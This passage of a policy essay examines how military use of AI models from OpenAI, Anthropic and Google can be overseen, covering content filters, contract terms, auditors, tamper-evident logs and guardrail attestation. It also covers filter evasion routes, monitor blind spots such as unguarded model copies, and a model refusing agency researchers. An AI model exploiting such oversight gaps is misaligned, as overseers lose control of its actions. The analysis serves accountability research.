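OpenAI may be able to check the Pentagon independently, but outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word for the result.

The filters are the most useful part, because OpenAI runs them itself. But they check only requests and answers. If an analyst asks which of 20 vehicles looks most like a missile launcher, the filter can't detect whether the answer ends up in a report or in a drone's instructions. OpenAI also did not explain who receives the alerts, and only cleared people could read the flagged conversations.

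The cleared staff are "in the loop", which could mean that they approve requests, watch them live or read the logs afterwards. If the network handled 100,000 requests a day, ten people each reading one request every two minutes could read 2,400 in an eight-hour shift, or 2.4% of the day's total.

The contract prohibits less than OpenAI's red line on weapons does. The published text bans independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 lets the military field autonomous weapons that pass its review, so a weapon that passed might comply with the contract and still cross OpenAI's red line. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. But the directive's date appears in a sentence about testing, and the ban refers to policy without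 a date, so lawyers could disagree about which policy applies once the Pentagon issues its overdue revision.

The March terms prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. They also bar Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the service unless they sign a new agreement. Because a filter often can't identify whose data a request covers, an investigator would need the analyst's orders and the source of the data to prove that tracking was deliberate. OpenAI could end the contract if it discovered a breach, but only after the surveillance had occurred.

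### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI's argument is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. A data link is one way around that, but there are others:

| How the military uses the model | What runs on the weapon | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the weapon | OpenAI's model | Yes |
| The model sends commands over a data link | A radio and an autopilot | Only if the link fails |
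| The model picks the targets before launch | An autopilot with a list of coordinates | No |
| The model writes the targeting software | That software | No |
| The model labels pictures to train a smaller model | The smaller model | No |

Delay limits which weapons can rely on a data link. Suppose it takes three seconds to send a picture and get an answer. In that time, a drone circling at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres and can easily wait, while an interceptor closing on a missile at 1,000 metres per second travels three kilometres. Cloud-only deployment therefore excludes very fast weapons and makes others unreliable under jamming, but a slow drone with good communications could take its orders from the cloud.

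If the model picks targets before launch, the system may not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the weapon itself doesn't select them. But if an officer approves a list of 50 targets without checking them, the model has in effect chosen whom to attack.

OpenAI's filters might stop some of these uses, but they would have trouble with the last two, because software that recognises vehicles looks much the same whether it is for a traffic camera or a drone. A model can also be one component of a weapon without choosing any targets. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that OpenAI was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, to turn voice commands into digital instructions. Its bid did not cover drone control, weapon integration or target selection.

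The cloud-only design can support the claim that no OpenAI model runs on board a weapon under this agreement, provided nobody can copy the model off the servers. OpenAI makes a much broader claim in its sentence about autonomous weapons.

### A supplier without access

Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits in its contract, one against lethal autonomous warfare and one against mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and in March it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

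Anthropic said in a court brief filed in April, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys Claude on classified systems. It can't run filters or other monitors there, enforce its usage policy, or directly see what users do. It also can't change a deployed model without the Pentagon's approval. Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government then tests it.

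If this account is right, Anthropic does not operate its public filters on the classified network, so results for those filters give a buyer no evidence of protection there. The model's training remains as a safeguard, but Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has different guardrails from the public version and is less likely to refuse work with classified material. The account also supports one of OpenAI's criticisms, that other companies relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

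Before the designation, one source close to the dispute told Axios that Anthropic had visibility and was confident that the military followed its policies, but another was sceptical. Both the confident source and the later filing could be right if Anthropic relied on what its partners and the Pentagon told it, though its confidence would then have depended on the organisations it was supposed to be checking.

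The companies also had opposite incentives. OpenAI wanted to reassure the public that it could see violations, while Anthropic wanted to convince a court that it could not interfere. The Pentagon had every reason to disprove Anthropic's account, but the government eventually dropped part of its argument, the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. No opponent has tested OpenAI's account in this way.

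### Filters that the government can adjust

Google reportedly accepted a third arrangement, under which it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* attributes these terms to an April report by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the deal. The Pentagon declined to comment. Google confirmed that it had amended its contract to let the Pentagon connect to its commercial models, without custom work, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. Google did not publish the terms on filters.

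An adjustment isn't necessarily harmful, since some units have good reason to ask about subjects such as nerve agents. But if the terms are as reported, someone would have to retest Google's filters after each adjustment.

The reported contract also says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says this wording carries no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. On his reading, such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

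More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified work, arguing that its representatives could not know how the military used the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the contract's terms "shameful" in a post. His post matches the reported terms, but it isn't clear whether he had seen the contract.

Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". An outsider can't assume that OpenAI's description of its own filters applies to the other six companies.

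### The case against a supplier veto

The Pentagon argues that the military should decide how to use its tools. Officials told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact, would be unworkable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

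The Pentagon also fears that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government backed this up in court with two examples. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

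This argument is serious because a filter that wrongly blocks a request during an attack could get people killed, and the company that set its threshold would not answer to the commander. But removing the supplier's control does not make the model predictable. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic points out that the same concern applies to all large language models, including those that replaced Claude.

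An inspector could receive records of a filter's operation without having the power to block requests. The Pentagon's objection to vetoes does not rule this out, but its reluctance to discuss individual uses afterwards suggests that the inspector should not be the supplier.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic has challenged two designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California permanently blocked one and found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

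The law in the California case is about the risk that an "adversary" compromises a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority there concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access after deployment. The majority did not require malicious intent, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did.

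On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the second designation remains in force.

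The ruling could discourage suppliers from asking for more control. If the ability to shape a model before deployment can be a supply-chain risk, the ability to update its filters during use seems even riskier. OpenAI says it has that ability, and the Pentagon accepted it in February. But President Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies from materially changing, without approval, AI systems the military depends on. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters may conflict with that requirement.

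### Who else could check?

Each possible checker lacks something:

| Checker | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Depends on the contract | Low, since it sells the system | Knows the model and its filters, but not the mission |
| Operating unit | Sees the requests and their purpose | Low, since it checks its own work | Knows the mission, but may not know AI |
| Pentagon testers | Can attack the system before and after deployment | Separate from the unit, but in the same department | Strong on weapons, with too few people |
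| Inspectors general | Can demand records and interview staff | Fairly high, but the president can dismiss them | Strong on investigations, weaker on AI |
| Congress | Can hold closed hearings and demand documents | High, but members may protect their party | Limited, though the Government Accountability Office can help |
| Outside auditors | Only what the government and supplier allow | High if neither controls their pay or findings | Potentially the best on attacks and AI |

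Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing inside government departments. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress and can examine classified work, although the defence secretary can stop some inquiries on national security grounds. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Congress has more independence, but it depends on what agencies and companies disclose. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. In November, President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with it on those requests, according to a news summary published with Defense Daily's *Project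 Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Contractors may still answer, but committees could get information later or in a different form.

Journalists can sometimes obtain contracts, though The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Such records can show what a company promised, but a reader would still need test results and logs to know whether a filter worked.

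An inspector general could combine several of these strengths by hiring cleared outside experts. The inspector general could legally demand the logs, and the experts could attack the filter and look for violations it missed. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no breach, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate would be about 0.1%. On a network with a million conversations a month, that still allows up to about 1,000 monthly breaches. The experts could publish the filter's version, how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, without revealing any conversation.

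### Logs that show when someone has changed them

An auditor needs to know whether anybody has edited the log. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible:

1. The system writes a numbered entry for each event, such as a request that the filter allowed.
2. It calculates a fingerprint from that entry and the fingerprint before it: *h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁). The function *H* gives a completely different result if anyone changes even one letter.
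3. Every hour, the system sends its latest fingerprint to the inspector general. A typical fingerprint has 32 bytes, and nobody can work out the entries from it.
4. An auditor later recalculates the fingerprints from the log and compares them with the ones the inspector general kept.

If somebody deletes entry 500, every later fingerprint changes. That person could recalculate them all, but couldn't alter the copies the inspector general already holds. Anyone who wants to rewrite an entry unnoticed therefore has at most an hour.

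Engineers can also arrange the fingerprints in a tree, where each one combines two from the level below. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. This suits a classified network, since the auditor doesn't have to read the other entries.

But an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the system failed to record an event, or whether an entry was false when it was written. Engineers can prevent gaps by building a gateway that releases each answer only after the log has accepted an entry for it. The auditor then needs evidence that this gateway was running.

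### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation can provide that evidence. On a classified network, it could work like this:

1. Auditors examine one version of the guardrail and record the fingerprint of its code.
2. A checker sends the machine a new random number, so that the machine can't reply with an old record.
3. A protected part of the chip takes the fingerprint of the guardrail as it loads. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
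4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the auditors' record.

If the signed record also covers the request and the response, as in Jin and colleagues' system, it shows that the guardrail ran on that exchange.

The proof relies on the secret key, which the organisation under inspection might be able to extract if it owns the machine. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access, which the Pentagon would have to any computer in its own data centre. To guard against this, inspectors could add seals, cameras or surprise visits.

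A zero-knowledge proof lets the checker avoid relying on the chip. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the filter's exact settings. For each request, the operator then produces a mathematical proof that this filter returned "allow", which the checker can verify without seeing the request or the settings. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than running the filter. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. That might be acceptable for spot checks, but not for every request. Proving a run of a small filter would take less computation.

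Neither method detects a second copy of the model that runs without the guardrail. Auditors would have to account for every copy, or for every computer on the network that could run one.

These tools could still address part of the Pentagon's objection to supplier vetoes. A supplier or an inspector general could confirm that the agreed filter ran on every recorded request, without reading the requests or being able to block them. The number of requests alone might reveal that an operation was under way, so the military could release the figures after a delay.

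All of this supports an operation claim, but it doesn't show how well the guardrail works. At Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 46%, a network could have valid proofs that the guardrail checked 1,000 violations and still have let about 460 of them through.

### Checks between rival states

Governments also make claims to each other about their control over military AI. These are harder to check because a rival government has less access than any domestic inspector, and it also has more reason to suspect a lie.

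States have long used confidence-building measures, steps that reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. In 1988, they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could largely see whether the other complied, because ships and missile launches are visible. Arms control treaties added inspections of physical objects. New START, which expired in February 2026, let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

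A limit in software is much harder to inspect. An inspector who reads a guardrail's code learns only what is on one machine that day. The military could install a different version minutes after she leaves, and satellites could not detect the change. It also has a legitimate reason to refuse the inspection, because the code could show an enemy how to get past the guardrail. Attestation would not help much, since each side would have to trust a chip that the other could have altered. Neither side is likely to connect a rival's measuring device to its nuclear command network.

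Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made an agreement of this kind in January 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither side could inspect the other's targeting computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. But the United States aimed some of its missiles at the open ocean, which would have reduced the harm from an accidental launch whether or not Russia believed the targets had changed. A software limit can therefore make an accident less dangerous even when it gives a rival little reassurance.

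In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gave diplomats a shared principle to build on, and it would make the discovery of an automated launch system more embarrassing for either country. But it did not define human control or describe a mechanism to ensure it, so in the terms used for guardrails, it expressed a goal and did not support even an existence claim.

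A simple calculation shows why a statement like this should change a rival's beliefs only slightly. Suppose one government thinks there is an 80% chance that the other keeps humans in control. It also thinks the other would sign with 90% probability if that were true, and with 80% probability if it were false. After the signature, its confidence should rise to

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 82%

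An action is more informative if a dishonest state would find it harder to take. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other government would let foreign observers watch a launch exercise if humans were in control, but only a 10% chance if they were not. An invitation would then raise the probability that humans are in control from 80% to about 95%.

Observers could watch two officers turn keys by hand, for example, and a physical switch takes longer to replace than software. But observers would see only the last step, and an AI system could still produce the false warning that persuades the officers to turn the keys.
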